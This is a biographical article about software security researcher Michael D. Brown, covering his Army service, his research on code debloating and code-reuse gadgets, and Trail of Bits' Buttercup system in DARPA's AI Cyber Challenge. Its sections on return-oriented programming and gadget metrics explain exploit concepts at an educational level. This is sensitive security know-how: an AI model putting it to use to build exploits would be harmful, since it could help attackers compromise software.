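# Michael D. Brown: Software Security Researcher and Leader of the Buttercup Team

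## Career: the Army, Georgia Tech, Trail of Bits and RunSybil

Michael D. Brown is an American software security researcher best known for Buttercup, a cyber reasoning system (software that finds and patches security flaws in other software without human help). He led the team that built it at Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. In August 2025 Buttercup took second place in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition run by the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, and won the firm $3 million (Trail of Bits, 2025). By June 2026 Brown had moved to RunSybil, where he was Head of Research. RunSybil is a start-up whose AI agent attacks its customers' software to find weak points.

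He came to software security after eight years as an Army helicopter pilot. His academic papers, which start in 2019, deal mostly with removing and rewriting program code. Several other researchers publish under the same name, and bibliographic databases combine their papers with his, so lists of his work can wrongly include papers on the human mitochondrial genome from the 1990s and one on speech recognition from 1982.

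### Basic concepts

Programmers write software as source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C or Java. For a language like C, a compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. The difference matters for security because some flaws exist only in the binary, where the compiler has rearranged and rewritten the code, and because outsiders examining a commercial program often have only the binary. JavaScript on a web page, by contrast, reaches the browser as source code.

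A bug is any flaw in a program, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take control of the machine. Suppose a C program copies whatever a user types into a block of memory without checking the length. Input that is too long will overwrite the memory next to the block, and an attacker who chooses the input carefully may be able to decide what the program does next. Many vulnerabilities are of other kinds. Some are logic errors in code that handles memory correctly, and a few, such as Spectre and Meltdown, come from the design of the processor.

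Researchers were looking for vulnerabilities long before the current wave of AI, using what Brown calls conventional software analysis, in which fixed algorithms examine a program. Static analysis examines the code without running it. A static tool might flag line 50 as unsafe, but the warning can be false, and the tool doesn't demonstrate whether it is. Dynamic analysis observes the program while it runs, so it covers only the behaviour that its inputs trigger.

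The most important dynamic tool in Brown's recent work is the fuzzer, which feeds a program very many inputs and keeps the ones that make it crash. He summed up the method as "try everything, brute force it" in Unsupervised Learning's *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* (2025), a podcast interview from two weeks after the AIxCC result. Anyone can reproduce a crash, so it is much better evidence than a warning. However, fuzzers take a long time, and they look for bugs in general, many of which would be no use to an attacker.

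Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI models that have learned from large amounts of text and code and produce text or code in response to a request. They can read a function and propose a repair in seconds, which no fuzzer can do, but they can also describe a nonexistent vulnerability as fluently as a real one.

### The Army

Brown earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Cincinnati and worked for about a year as a software engineer. He told Unsupervised Learning that he found the job dull and joined the Army to fly helicopters. The Org, a website of company organisation charts and staff profiles, lists his service as April 2009 to September 2017.

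Brown flew the UH-60M, a model of the Black Hawk transport helicopter. He was first posted to Fort Riley in Kansas, then flew out of Camp Dwyer in south-west Afghanistan, and later moved to the 82nd Airborne Division. He belonged to an air assault battalion that mainly carried infantry, though in Afghanistan his crews also escorted medical evacuation helicopters.

Brown was also an Aviation Mission Survivability Officer, and his duties included teaching junior pilots how missions and aircraft survive enemy action. His lessons used the idea of a kill chain, the series of things that must all go right for an enemy to bring down a helicopter. Each has its own probability, and a crew that reduces any one of those probabilities to zero defeats the attack. Security specialists borrowed the same term for the steps of a computer intrusion. Brown has since used the arithmetic of loss rates from his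 lessons to explain why small errors add up when a language model has to solve many problems in a row.

Brown did "basically nothing in computing" during his Army years, he said in *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026), an interview with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). His move into security research was therefore close to a fresh start, built on an undergraduate degree that was by then most of a decade old.

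### Georgia Tech

Near the end of his time in the Army, Brown enrolled in an online master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech. After finishing it, he began a doctorate there while working at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which he described to OpenSSF as the university's "applied research arm". The Org lists him as a Senior Research Scientist at the institute from July 2017 to September 2021, which overlaps with the end of his military service by about two months.

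His doctoral research was on security-oriented software analysis and transformation. Analysis means automatically finding out what a program does and where it is weak, and transformation means automatically changing it, ideally so that it is harder to attack but still does its job. He published his first papers on debloating, the removal of code that a program's users do not need, in 2019, while he was a doctoral student. He continued this work after leaving Georgia Tech and published a broad comparison of debloating tools in 2023.

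Brown says he began applying AI to security problems in 2018 or 2019 and first worked on a DARPA programme in 2019. Language models were not yet the dominant kind of AI, so researchers generally had to pick a type of model, find or make suitable data and train the model for each security task. Brown co-authored a 2023 USENIX Security Symposium paper on one result of this approach, VulChecker, a graph-based tool for locating vulnerabilities in source code. He had been using machine learning on security problems for several years before ChatGPT came out, so his later caution about language models does not come from an outsider to AI, though it can sometimes sound that way.

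Brown did not complete his doctorate, so his highest degree is a master's. His speaker profile at the RSA Conference, a large annual security conference, describes him as a former PhD student with the status "ABD", or "all but dissertation". In the American system, this informal term means that a student has completed the required courses and examinations but has not written and defended a dissertation. The Org still lists him as pursuing the doctorate, but Brown himself uses the word "former", and his own account is more reliable.

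### Trail of Bits

Brown joined Trail of Bits in September 2021, according to The Org. He already knew the firm's work because, as a researcher, he had relied on open-source tools that companies like it released at the end of government research projects.

Trail of Bits, which started in 2012, is a research and consulting firm with clients in defence, technology, finance and blockchain. It designs new security technology and reviews other organisations' products before release. The company says it was founded in response to a "knowledge-hoarding problem", in which security firms competed by keeping their methods secret and the same vulnerabilities kept coming back. It therefore chose to publish its work. Brown told OpenSSF that the firm releases tools and findings as far as its clients allow, but that some government programmes are too sensitive and some commercial clients do not want audit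 results made public. In an undated presentation to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, Trail of Bits put its staff at 120.

Brown was a Principal Security Engineer and led the company's research group on AI and machine-learning security. The group mainly applied AI to long-standing security problems that conventional methods had failed to solve. To a lesser degree, it also studied the security of AI systems themselves, where attackers may target the model, its data or the software around it. Much of Brown's own work was for the US Department of Defense and covered both conventional and AI-driven tools, according to the biographical note in Brown, *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*.

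That document comes from the smaller line of work. An Army office responsible for intelligence, electronic warfare and sensors had asked industry how to automate the production of an "AI bill of materials", or AIBOM, for its Project Linchpin programme. The Army wanted this to list in detail the components used to build, train, validate and configure an AI model, along with their supply-chain relationships. The idea extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of an ordinary program so that an organisation can check whether a flaw found in a widely used component affects it. In February 2024 Brown published *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, a summary of Trail of Bits' recommendations. He also co-wrote the company's advice to the White House science office on national priorities for AI.

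In June 2024 he announced a training course for companies that were adding AI to their products. He explained in Trail of Bits' *Announcing AI/ML safety and security trainings* (2024) that the firm, while helping clients deploy AI systems, had found gaps in their security teams' knowledge where machine learning meets systems security. A team might know how to defend a server, for example, but not know what new targets a model running on it gives an attacker. The course was meant to fill these gaps and give the teams tools for securing the whole process of building and running AI.

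Buttercup belongs to the main line of work and took up much of Brown's last two years or so at the firm. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), Trail of Bits' slides from the team's talk at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2025, lists him as overall team lead and lead designer, with Ian Smith as co-designer. It also lists separate leads for patching, vulnerability discovery and several other parts of the system, so the overall design is Brown's, but many engineers worked out the details.

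### RunSybil

Brown was still at Trail of Bits when he appeared on a podcast in November 2025, and by June 2026 he was giving his title as Head of Research at RunSybil. Neither he nor the company seems to have announced the move, and its exact date does not appear to be public.

Two later sources appear to contradict this, but both are weak evidence. OpenSSF introduced Brown as a Trail of Bits engineer in an interview published in February 2026, but he says in it that the public version of Buttercup has been out for about a month, which dates the recording to around September 2025. The RSA Conference profile still listed him at Trail of Bits in September 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it.

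Ari Herbert-Voss and Vlad Ionescu founded RunSybil in 2023. Herbert-Voss had joined OpenAI in 2019 as its first security research hire, and Ionescu had led teams at Meta whose job was to attack the company's own systems. In March 2026 the start-up raised $40 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*.

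Its product, Sybil, is an AI agent that carries out penetration tests, in which a system's owner has someone attack it to find its weaknesses. Companies usually hire specialists to do this at set times. RunSybil argues for automation, saying that software now changes too often for that schedule to make sense. Sybil attacks running applications and continues as the customer releases new code. Without human involvement, it explores the system, tests the boundaries between what different users may do, combines vulnerabilities to find a path to sensitive data, and documents what it found. Ionescu, a founder of the company, told Goldman that customers had found critical vulnerabilities that traditional methods had missed, but he didn't name a customer or describe any of the vulnerabilities.

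The job also changes how Brown approaches security. In most of his earlier research, he analyzed a program's source code or binary to find flaws or code that could be safely removed. An agent like Sybil starts with a live system, as an outside attacker would.

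## Research on removing and rewriting program code

Brown's first papers were about debloating, which removes unneeded code from programs. Programs accumulate this code in two main ways. Developers keep adding features, and hardly anyone uses all of them. The data-transfer program curl, for example, supports 23 protocols. Programs also load whole libraries of shared code to call a handful of functions. The unneeded code takes up space, may contain vulnerabilities, and gives attackers more material for a code reuse attack.

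### Code reuse attacks

In a code reuse attack, an attacker exploits a flaw, such as an unchecked copy into memory, to redirect a program to instructions it already contains. This gets around a defence in modern systems, which refuse to execute memory that the program can write to and so prevent attackers from running malicious instructions they have written there.

These instructions come in gadgets, which are short sequences that end in a return or an indirect jump or call. The attacker may be able to choose the address where that last instruction sends the processor, so one gadget can lead to another. In return-oriented programming, the usual form of the attack, the attacker writes a list of gadget addresses onto the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its return addresses. Each return starts the next gadget on the list. Four gadgets can be enough to open a command shell. Three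 load values into the processor's registers, and the fourth makes the system call that starts the shell.

Researchers who built debloating tools wanted a number to show that their tools improved security. Nobody can count the undiscovered vulnerabilities in deleted code, but existing programs can easily count the gadgets in a binary. Several papers therefore reported a lower gadget count as evidence of better security, reasoning that fewer gadgets leave an attacker less code to reuse.

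### Removing features with CARVE

Many debloating tools find unneeded code by running the program. The user supplies test cases for the features to keep, and a tool such as CHISEL repeatedly deletes some code, rebuilds the program and checks that it still passes. Tests rarely cover everything, so the tool may delete a security check because the tests pass without it.

Brown and Pande (2019), in *CARVE*, proposed that developers mark the code by hand instead. Santosh Pande co-wrote all three of the Georgia Tech papers described here with Brown. With CARVE, a developer marks the code for each feature with a comment that names the feature. The user then lists the features to remove, and CARVE deletes the marked code from a copy of the source before compilation. It analyses C and C++ syntax to find where a marked function ends, and keeps lines that a neighbouring feature also uses.

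Developers can also supply replacement code, which was the new idea in CARVE. For example, a program might check a user's credentials by one of two methods before running a protected function. If a tool only deletes one method, the program still compiles, but anyone who requests the deleted method reaches the protected function without a check. Replacement code can stop the program before that happens. It can also make a server reply that a removed feature is not implemented, where otherwise the client might assume that the connection had failed.

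Brown and Pande tested CARVE on four network programs and libraries, removing features at three levels of aggressiveness. Each of the 12 runs took less than five seconds, and the aggressive setting removed 31.3% of the lines of code on average. Most of the work was marking the code, which took about 5 comments per thousand lines for libcurl, the library behind curl, but more than 60 for libmodbus, a library for industrial equipment. CARVE also needs the source code, and the soundness of the result depends on how well the developer marks it.

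Moderate debloating removed two of libcurl's six known vulnerabilities, and aggressive debloating removed only one, because the two settings removed different sets of features.

### Why a lower gadget count can mislead

In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) challenged the standard evidence that debloating improves security. They compared 21 debloated variants with the original programs. Twelve came from CARVE and nine from CHISEL, which they ran on small command-line programs. The gadget count fell in every variant, by 2% to 84%.

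Many of the remaining gadgets, however, were new. According to the paper's table, new gadgets made up between 33% and 72% of those left after debloating, and they were the majority in 10 of the 21 variants. (The paper's prose gives a minimum of 35% and a majority in 12 variants, which doesn't match the table.)

Deleting source code can create gadgets because it changes how the compiler optimises the surrounding code. Brown and Pande removed eight lines from libcurl's `curl_version` function. The original had a branch near its end, which split the instructions there into three blocks. Without the branch, the compiler merged the blocks and could rearrange the instructions more freely. One of the three original return-ending gadgets disappeared, but two new ones appeared, so the shorter function had more gadgets than before.

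Gadgets can also appear by accident. Instructions on common Intel and AMD processors vary in length, so an attacker can make the processor start in the middle of one. The bytes `83 C0 5B C3` normally mean "add 91 to a register, then return". If the processor starts two bytes later, it runs `5B C3`, which means "load a value from the stack, then return" and is a useful gadget. Changing the program's bytes can remove some of these gadgets and create others.

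An attacker needs the right gadgets, and a large number of them may not help. Brown and Pande therefore proposed four metrics of how useful the gadgets are:

- **Expressivity** is the number of necessary kinds of operation, such as addition or loading a register, for which the program has at least one gadget. A practical exploit needs 11 kinds. One that also defeats address randomisation, a defence that loads code at unpredictable addresses, needs 35. Running any computation at all needs 17.
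- **Quality** measures how easily gadgets fit into a chain. Each gadget starts at zero and gains points for side effects, such as overwriting a register that the attacker needs, so a higher score means a harder gadget to use. The scoring extends earlier work by Andreas Follner and colleagues.
- **Special-purpose availability** covers gadgets that do particular jobs, such as calling the operating system or keeping a chain going without returns.
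- **Locality** is the percentage of remaining gadgets that are unchanged and at the same address as before. Low locality is good for the defender, because an exploit written for the original program will probably fail on the debloated one.

The shorter workshop version of *Is Less Really More?* proposed only two metrics, expressivity and special-purpose availability. Brown and Pande also released the Gadget Set Analyzer, a program that compares an original binary with its variants and calculates the metrics, usually in less than 30 seconds.

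Aggressive debloating of libcurl shows the difference between counting gadgets and assessing them. The count fell by 40%, which earlier papers would have reported as a clear success. The other measurements were mixed:

| Measure | Original libcurl | Aggressively debloated |
|---|---|---|
| Operations available for a practical exploit (of 11) | 9 | 10 |
| Operations available for an exploit that defeats address randomisation (of 35) | 25 | 24 |
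| Operations available for arbitrary computation (of 17) | 10 | 10 |
| Gadgets that call the operating system | 4 | 4, all new |
| Dispatcher gadgets for jump-based chains | 8 | 3 |

Debloating libcurl left an attacker with thousands fewer gadgets but provided one of the two operations still missing for a practical exploit. It also left fewer dispatchers for jump-based attacks, so it would be too strong to say that debloating simply made the library less secure.

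Expressivity rose on at least one level in 4 of the 21 variants, all produced by CARVE, Brown and Pande's own tool. CHISEL generally reduced expressivity, but on much simpler programs. In more than half of the variants, at least one type of gadget became noticeably easier to chain. The locality results were clearly good, with zero locality in 19 variants and 0.5% or less in the other two.

Brown and Pande suggested using the metrics to correct a bad result. Conservative debloating of libcurl had increased expressivity on two levels and added a gadget that calls the operating system. They ran CARVE again but kept the SCP and RTSP protocols, which they had removed the first time. This reversed the increase on one level, cancelled it on the other and reduced the number of operating-system gadgets. It also added one gadget of another special type, which duplicated one already in the program.

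The evidence is indirect, since the paper compares sets of gadgets rather than working exploits. The Gadget Set Analyzer also calculates expressivity only from short gadgets that end in a return instruction, and it doesn't examine the shared libraries that a program loads, where an attacker could find more gadgets.

### Gadgets from compiler optimisation

Compiler optimisation might change a program's gadgets even more than small deletions do, since it restructures the whole program to make it faster or smaller. In *Not So Fast* (2020, final version October 2021), Brown, Pruett, Robert Bigelow, Girish Mururu and Pande tested this with GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. They built 1,187 variants of 20 programs, some at the compilers' standard optimisation levels and others with a single optimisation isolated.

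Optimised programs were generally more useful to an attacker. At the standard optimisation levels, more than two-thirds of the useful gadgets in every optimised program were new. Of the 105 optimised variants whose unoptimised version did not already cover every operation, 91 gained expressivity on at least one level. But the number of available types of special-purpose gadget rose in only 22% of variants, fell in 28% and stayed the same in the rest.

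Several optimisations contributed, most with small effects, often because they moved code around. Moving code changes the distances stored in jump instructions, and if a distance includes the byte `C3`, an attacker can use that byte as a return instruction. Other optimisations copied return instructions, and each copy produced a new set of gadgets from the bytes before it. One Clang optimisation, tail-call elimination, produced by design a sequence that also works as a special-purpose gadget.

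Brown and colleagues then tried to undo the security harm from compiler optimisation while keeping its speed gains. They used Egalito, a tool by David Williams-King and colleagues that converts a binary into an editable form and rebuilds it. Their five additions to Egalito merged duplicate returns and jumps, inserted harmless filler instructions and reordered functions to remove accidental gadgets. In 17 of the programs, compiled at the highest optimisation level, these changes removed an average of 31.8% of the useful gadgets and 34% of the special-purpose types. The programs ran 0.2% faster on average, and the worst slowdown was 3.3%.

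Recompiling the libcurl binary fully reversed the increase in useful gadgets caused by optimisation with GCC, but only partly reversed it with Clang. With GCC, optimisation had raised the count from 5,218 to 6,866, and recompiling lowered it to 4,857. With Clang, optimisation had raised it from 4,448 to 6,750, and recompiling lowered it to 5,239. The remaining gadgets were about as easy to chain as before. For tail-call elimination, the researchers tested turning the optimisation off, but this slowed programs by 14% on average, which they judged too much.

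Brown and colleagues point out that gadgets are not vulnerabilities. An attacker still needs a flaw that gives control of the program, so removing gadgets limits what an attacker can do with a flaw that the developers missed. The method is also limited by Egalito, which requires binaries that can run at any memory address and could not process programs that used C++ exceptions, the language's standard way of handling errors.

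Binary rewriters such as Egalito change a program without its source code. Brown co-authored a comparison of these tools in 2022. He also co-authored IRENE (2024), a toolchain for micropatching, in which an engineer makes a small repair directly to a binary. Micropatching is useful when the source code is missing or nobody can rebuild the program safely.

### How well debloating tools work

At Trail of Bits, Brown returned to debloating to study the broader question of whether the tools work well enough for people to use. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs with 12 metrics. The version published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024 was joint work by Brown, Adam Meily, Eric Kilmer and Ronald Eytchison of Trail of Bits and Brian Fairservice, Akshay Sood and Jonathan Dorn of the software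 research firm GrammaTech. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

The authors left out one popular metric, the removal of known vulnerabilities, which Brown and Pande had used to evaluate CARVE. They argued that a patch is usually a better remedy for a known flaw. For an unknown flaw, success depends mainly on where the flaw is and which code the user needs, so it is a poor measure of the tool. CARVE's uneven results on libcurl fit this argument.

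They started with 31 candidate tools, obtained the source code of 24 and built 17. They then excluded seven more, including CARVE, which they dropped because it requires manual marking. Two of the remaining ten, BinRec-ToB and CHISEL-GT, were their own. This is a possible conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it biased the results in their favor, since BinRec-ToB failed to debloat any program.

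The test programs ranged from simple utilities to the nginx web server and the image-processing program ImageMagick. Overall, 42.5% of attempts produced a program that could complete a demanding test of the features it was supposed to keep, but only 22% did for medium- and high-complexity programs.

A program could pass this test and still be unsound, so the team built DIFFER, a testing tool that runs the original and debloated programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The outputs should match for features the user kept and differ for features the user removed. The user supplies seed inputs for both kinds of feature, and DIFFER generates variations on them, as a fuzzer does. It reports crashes and unexpected results for a person to check, because a harmless difference, such as a timestamp, can look like an error.

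The team ran DIFFER for up to 12 hours on each of the 90 programs that had passed the earlier test. It found errors or crashes in 25. Another 39 showed no such faults but still contained features that the debloating tool should have removed. That left 26 successes, or 13% of the 200 combinations of debloating tool and program.

The 13% figure is strict because the failures include the 39 programs that worked but kept unwanted features, as well as 15 combinations that the tools could not handle at all. Brown (2024) listed those 15 separately in his talk on the evaluation. However, DIFFER cannot try every input, so it may have missed faults in some of the 26.

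The success rate varied with the kind of code being removed. Twenty of the 26 successes came from the two tools that remove library code the program never calls, which is a relatively safe task. The other six came from attempts to remove features that some users need and others do not. The paper reports 180 such attempts, although running eight tools on 20 programs would make 160. The success rate for these attempts is below 4% with either total.

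Even successful debloating brought little measurable benefit. Only program size and locality improved consistently, and 109 of 136 debloated variants had a locality of zero. The other gadget metrics changed little on average. Brown and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks and risks of debloating currently outweigh its benefits for most users. They noted, however, that the tools may have removed unknown vulnerabilities, which no metric could count. They also suggested generating CARVE's replacement code automatically, perhaps with techniques from automatic program repair.

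Later work has mostly supported these criticisms. In the survey *SoK*, Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024) described CARVE's replacement code as a way to avoid introducing vulnerabilities, but said that balancing robustness against removal needs more work. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) compares the vulnerabilities that debloating removes with those it introduces, which addresses a risk that gadget counts don't measure.

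The most detailed follow-up comes partly from debloating researchers whose work Brown and Pande had criticised. Ashish Gehani and Fareed Zaffar helped create TRIMMER, one of the tools whose creators had cited lower gadget counts in 2018. They later co-wrote *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal et al., 2026), which describes gadget counts as an imperfect proxy for security. The researchers debloated 11 programs by hand and used the results as a standard for judging eight tools.

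The tools that rely on test runs deleted up to 94% of the lines they should have kept. The tools that analyse code without running it rarely deleted anything necessary, but on average they kept 77% of the functions they should have removed. Blade, a test-driven tool, removed a check that stops the file-deletion program `rm` from following directory links in circles. When Blade ran its tests, the modified `rm` deleted a system directory and crashed the debloating process.

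Bilal and colleagues also identified a problem that better test inputs alone cannot solve. Some error-handling code runs only when the computer itself fails, for instance when a disk is faulty, so a test-driven tool will tend to treat that code as unnecessary. DIFFER has the same limit because it varies a program's inputs but would not normally reproduce a failing disk.

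## Buttercup and the AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC required systems to find specific vulnerabilities in open-source software, prove that they exist and repair them, all without human help. Debloating, by contrast, removes code without first finding the flaws in it.

DARPA ran a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning AIxCC team's paper on its system, the earlier contest used simplified binaries in a controlled setting, while AIxCC used real programs and put language models at the centre. Trail of Bits had entered the Cyber Grand Challenge with a system called Cyberdyne, which spread its work over many independent nodes so that if one failed, the others kept running. Trail of Bits (2024) planned to build its AIxCC entry on the same principle, but reliability was still Buttercup's main weakness.

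### Rules and scoring

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final. Members of Team Atlanta, the winner, led it, with co-authors from two other finalists and from the company that ran the competition. Brown and the remaining finalists gave them feedback.

In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges. Each challenge was a version of an open-source project, such as curl or the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 challenges, a vulnerability could be anywhere in the code, and in the other 32 it was in a recent change. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most written by hand so that language models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

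A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a static analysis warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links findings about the same vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

Patches earned more points than proofs because they save developers more work. A wrong bundle lost points because it wastes developers' time. A last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one, except for bundles, which teams could revise until the deadline.

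The organisers also reduced a team's score on each challenge if too many of its submissions were wrong. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%.

The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from all the teams. A patch that stopped only the crash its own team had found could therefore fail. According to its *AIxCC finals* (2025), Trail of Bits tried to exploit this rule by submitting proofs that might break its rivals' patches.

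### From application to final

Trail of Bits announced its entry on 14 December 2023, the day after registration opened, and applied to the small business track. In March 2024, DARPA awarded $1 million each to seven companies, including Trail of Bits, to build a system (DARPA, 2024). The team had about three months to develop Buttercup and submitted the first version on 15 July.

The semifinal took place at DEF CON in August 2024 and used five programs, including nginx and the Linux kernel. Trail of Bits (2024) reported before the event that each system would have four hours and $100 of language model queries per challenge. Buttercup was the first system to patch a vulnerability in nginx and the first to patch six bugs overall. DARPA gave the top seven teams $2 million each and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). Most sources put the original field at 42 teams, although Trail of Bits (2024)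 gave 39 when it announced the result.

The team learned from the semifinal that Buttercup needed to handle Java programs better. The final would also be much larger and have more complicated scoring. The engineers kept the overall design but rewrote almost everything else, partly to make the system more robust and partly to make it easy to scale up or down. The finals began in April 2025 with the first of three unscored exhibition rounds. The scored round was under way by early July, and DARPA announced the result on 8 August.

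### The team

Brown led the team and the system's design. Ian Smith, his co-designer, also led vulnerability discovery. Ronald Eytchison led seed generation with language models, Evan Downing led the component that supplies context about the code, and Riccardo Schirone led the patcher. Brown told OpenSSF that the patcher was the project's biggest success and credited Schirone with it. Eric Kilmer and Francesco Bertolaccini jointly led orchestration, the coordination of all these parts, for the semifinal, and Henrik Brodin led it for the final. Alessandro Gario and Brad Swain made practice challenges to test the system.

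Published team sizes differ because they count different people. Trail of Bits counted 19 engineers in August 2024, including four who had helped only in the early stages. The 2025 DEF CON slides list 14 people and mark five of them as working on the semifinal, which leaves nine others. The project page, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, lists 11. The team for the final therefore probably had about ten people.

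### How Buttercup found and patched a vulnerability

Suppose a change to an image library has introduced a vulnerability. The library reads a length from the image file and copies that many bytes into a block of memory without checking that they fit.

Buttercup first downloads the code and compiles it both with and without sanitizers. Sanitizers are extra checks that stop the program when it does something unsafe, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Without these checks, such a write might corrupt memory while the program keeps running.

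Next, Buttercup fuzzes the library, using the standard fuzzers libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. It does this through harnesses, small programs that pass the fuzzer's input to one part of the code. Many copies of the fuzzer run short sessions on different harnesses, while other processes merge the useful inputs into a shared collection so that each copy can build on what the others find.

A fuzzer that starts from random bytes may take a long time to produce anything the library accepts as an image. Buttercup therefore uses a language model to read the harness and the surrounding code and write short Python programs that generate seeds. Some seeds give the fuzzer a starting point, and others target a function it has not yet reached. The fuzzer then quickly changes the seeds, and one of the changed files might contain a length that is too large. The sanitizer stops the program, and Buttercup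 keeps the file as a proof of vulnerability.

The language model can also look for the vulnerability itself and write an input to trigger it. This was the most expensive of its seed generation tasks. It was also a change of plan, since Trail of Bits had written in March 2024 that it would avoid using language models to identify new vulnerabilities.

The fuzzer will probably find the same flaw many times. Each crash has a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program stopped. Buttercup discards any crash whose trace it has already recorded, then groups crashes with similar traces. If one patch later fixes two groups, Buttercup merges them, because they probably have the same cause.

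To write a patch, the language model needs more of the code than the line that crashed. The fault in the image library might be in a different function, the one that read the length from the file. Buttercup uses two conventional tools, tree-sitter and CodeQuery, to build a searchable model of the program. The language model can query it for the definition of a function or data type, so it does not have to read the whole codebase.

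The patcher consists of language model agents in three roles: software engineer, security engineer and quality engineer. They work out the cause, choose a repair and write it. For each piece of code to be changed, the model returns the old text and its replacement. Ordinary code controls most of the handoffs between agents, and a language model chooses the next step only when something has gone wrong. (Other descriptions divide the work more finely. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) counts seven agents, and Zhang and colleagues count four.)

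Buttercup then rebuilds the library, runs the project's tests and tries the patch against up to 15 proofs of vulnerability for each sanitizer. If the patch fails, an agent examines the failure and suggests what to change in the next attempt. If it passes, Buttercup submits it and bundles it with the matching proof. Buttercup never submitted a patch for a vulnerability it had not triggered.

The patcher was fairly small, at less than 6,000 lines of Python. Its preferred model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only about $600 of the $21,100 that Buttercup spent on language models in the final went to OpenAI. Almost all the rest went to Anthropic, so most of the money probably paid for generating seeds and searching for vulnerabilities, not for patching. The team used no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were generally more expensive.

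### Exhibition rounds and final result

Buttercup had mixed results in the exhibition rounds, according to the team's DEF CON slides. It was the best system in the first round, where it found and patched a vulnerability in both challenges. This cost about $1,000 of the $30,000 available.

In the second round, Buttercup crashed after processing 3 of the 18 challenges because its vulnerability discovery component could not handle a long filename. The team later repeated the round and reported success on every challenge. In the third round, Buttercup found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges.

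In the scored final, Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. It finished second with 219.4 points and won $3 million. It spent about $40,000, less than a third of its budget. The seven competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

Like the other six teams' systems, Buttercup also found at least one vulnerability that the organisers had not planted. It was the only system to correctly handle a planted arithmetic overflow in the video decoder dav1d. Detecting that flaw required a different sanitizer from the usual one for memory errors. Several other teams had included the right sanitizer but still missed the vulnerability.

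Trail of Bits reported an accuracy of about 90% across all types of submission. Buttercup was right on 28 of 31 proofs, 19 of 24 patches, all 19 bundles and its only verdict on a warning, for a total of 67 out of 75 (89%). Its accuracy on patches alone was 79%.

Buttercup was weaker in two areas, although the slides attribute its success to accuracy and good scores across all the tasks. It judged just 1 of the 13 static analysis warnings because it answered only when one of its own proofs matched the warning, so it could never identify a false one. Java also remained a relative weakness, producing 29% of Buttercup's points compared with half of third-placed Theori's.

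### Comparison with Team Atlanta and Theori

The category scores below come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the results presentation by Carney, DARPA’s programme manager. The spending figures come from Trail of Bits.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of vulnerability | 79.7 | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Patches | 171.1 | 101.2 | 110.3 |
| Verdicts on warnings | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
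| Bundles | 136.4 | 65.3 | 53.6 |
| Accuracy penalty | −0.4 | −0.6 | −16.3 |
| **Final score** | **392.8** | **219.4** | **210.7** |
| Total spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Spending per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |

Trail of Bits beat Theori because it made fewer mistakes. Before the accuracy penalty, Theori had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori's system, RoboDuck, gave language model agents much more control than Buttercup did. It also submitted up to two patches without a proof of vulnerability for every patch that had one. Fewer than a third of its patches were correct. With a more cautious submission policy, it might have finished second.

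Trail of Bits described Buttercup as remarkably efficient. It was certainly cheaper per point than Team Atlanta's system, but Theori's was cheaper still.

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin with a system called Atlantis. Like Buttercup, Atlantis combined language models with conventional software analysis, but it used many more techniques side by side, so if one failed on a vulnerability, another might succeed. It had several independent ways of finding bugs, some custom fuzzers and eight patching agents.

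Much of Atlanta's lead, however, came from its system continuing to run. Zhang and colleagues divide the final into seven phases and find that Buttercup's score levelled off after the third and Theori's after the fourth. The likely cause of both was Wireshark, which appeared in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses each took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, roughly a terabyte in total, and could fill a system's disks. This is a hypothesis, because the teams sent the organisers only some of their systems' records.

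The stall makes it hard to judge Buttercup's design from the result. The final score probably understates how many vulnerabilities the design could have found and patched on working machines. The low spending may also be misleading, since a stalled system stops running up costs. But competitors had to build a system that could run unattended for days, so reliability was part of the task. Team Atlanta also wrote that balancing innovation with stability had been its greatest challenge.

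Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the vulnerabilities were to find and patch by running simpler tools on them in a laboratory. Ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given the proofs of vulnerability. The researchers concluded that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Buttercup's second place is therefore weak evidence that it needed its more elaborate parts.

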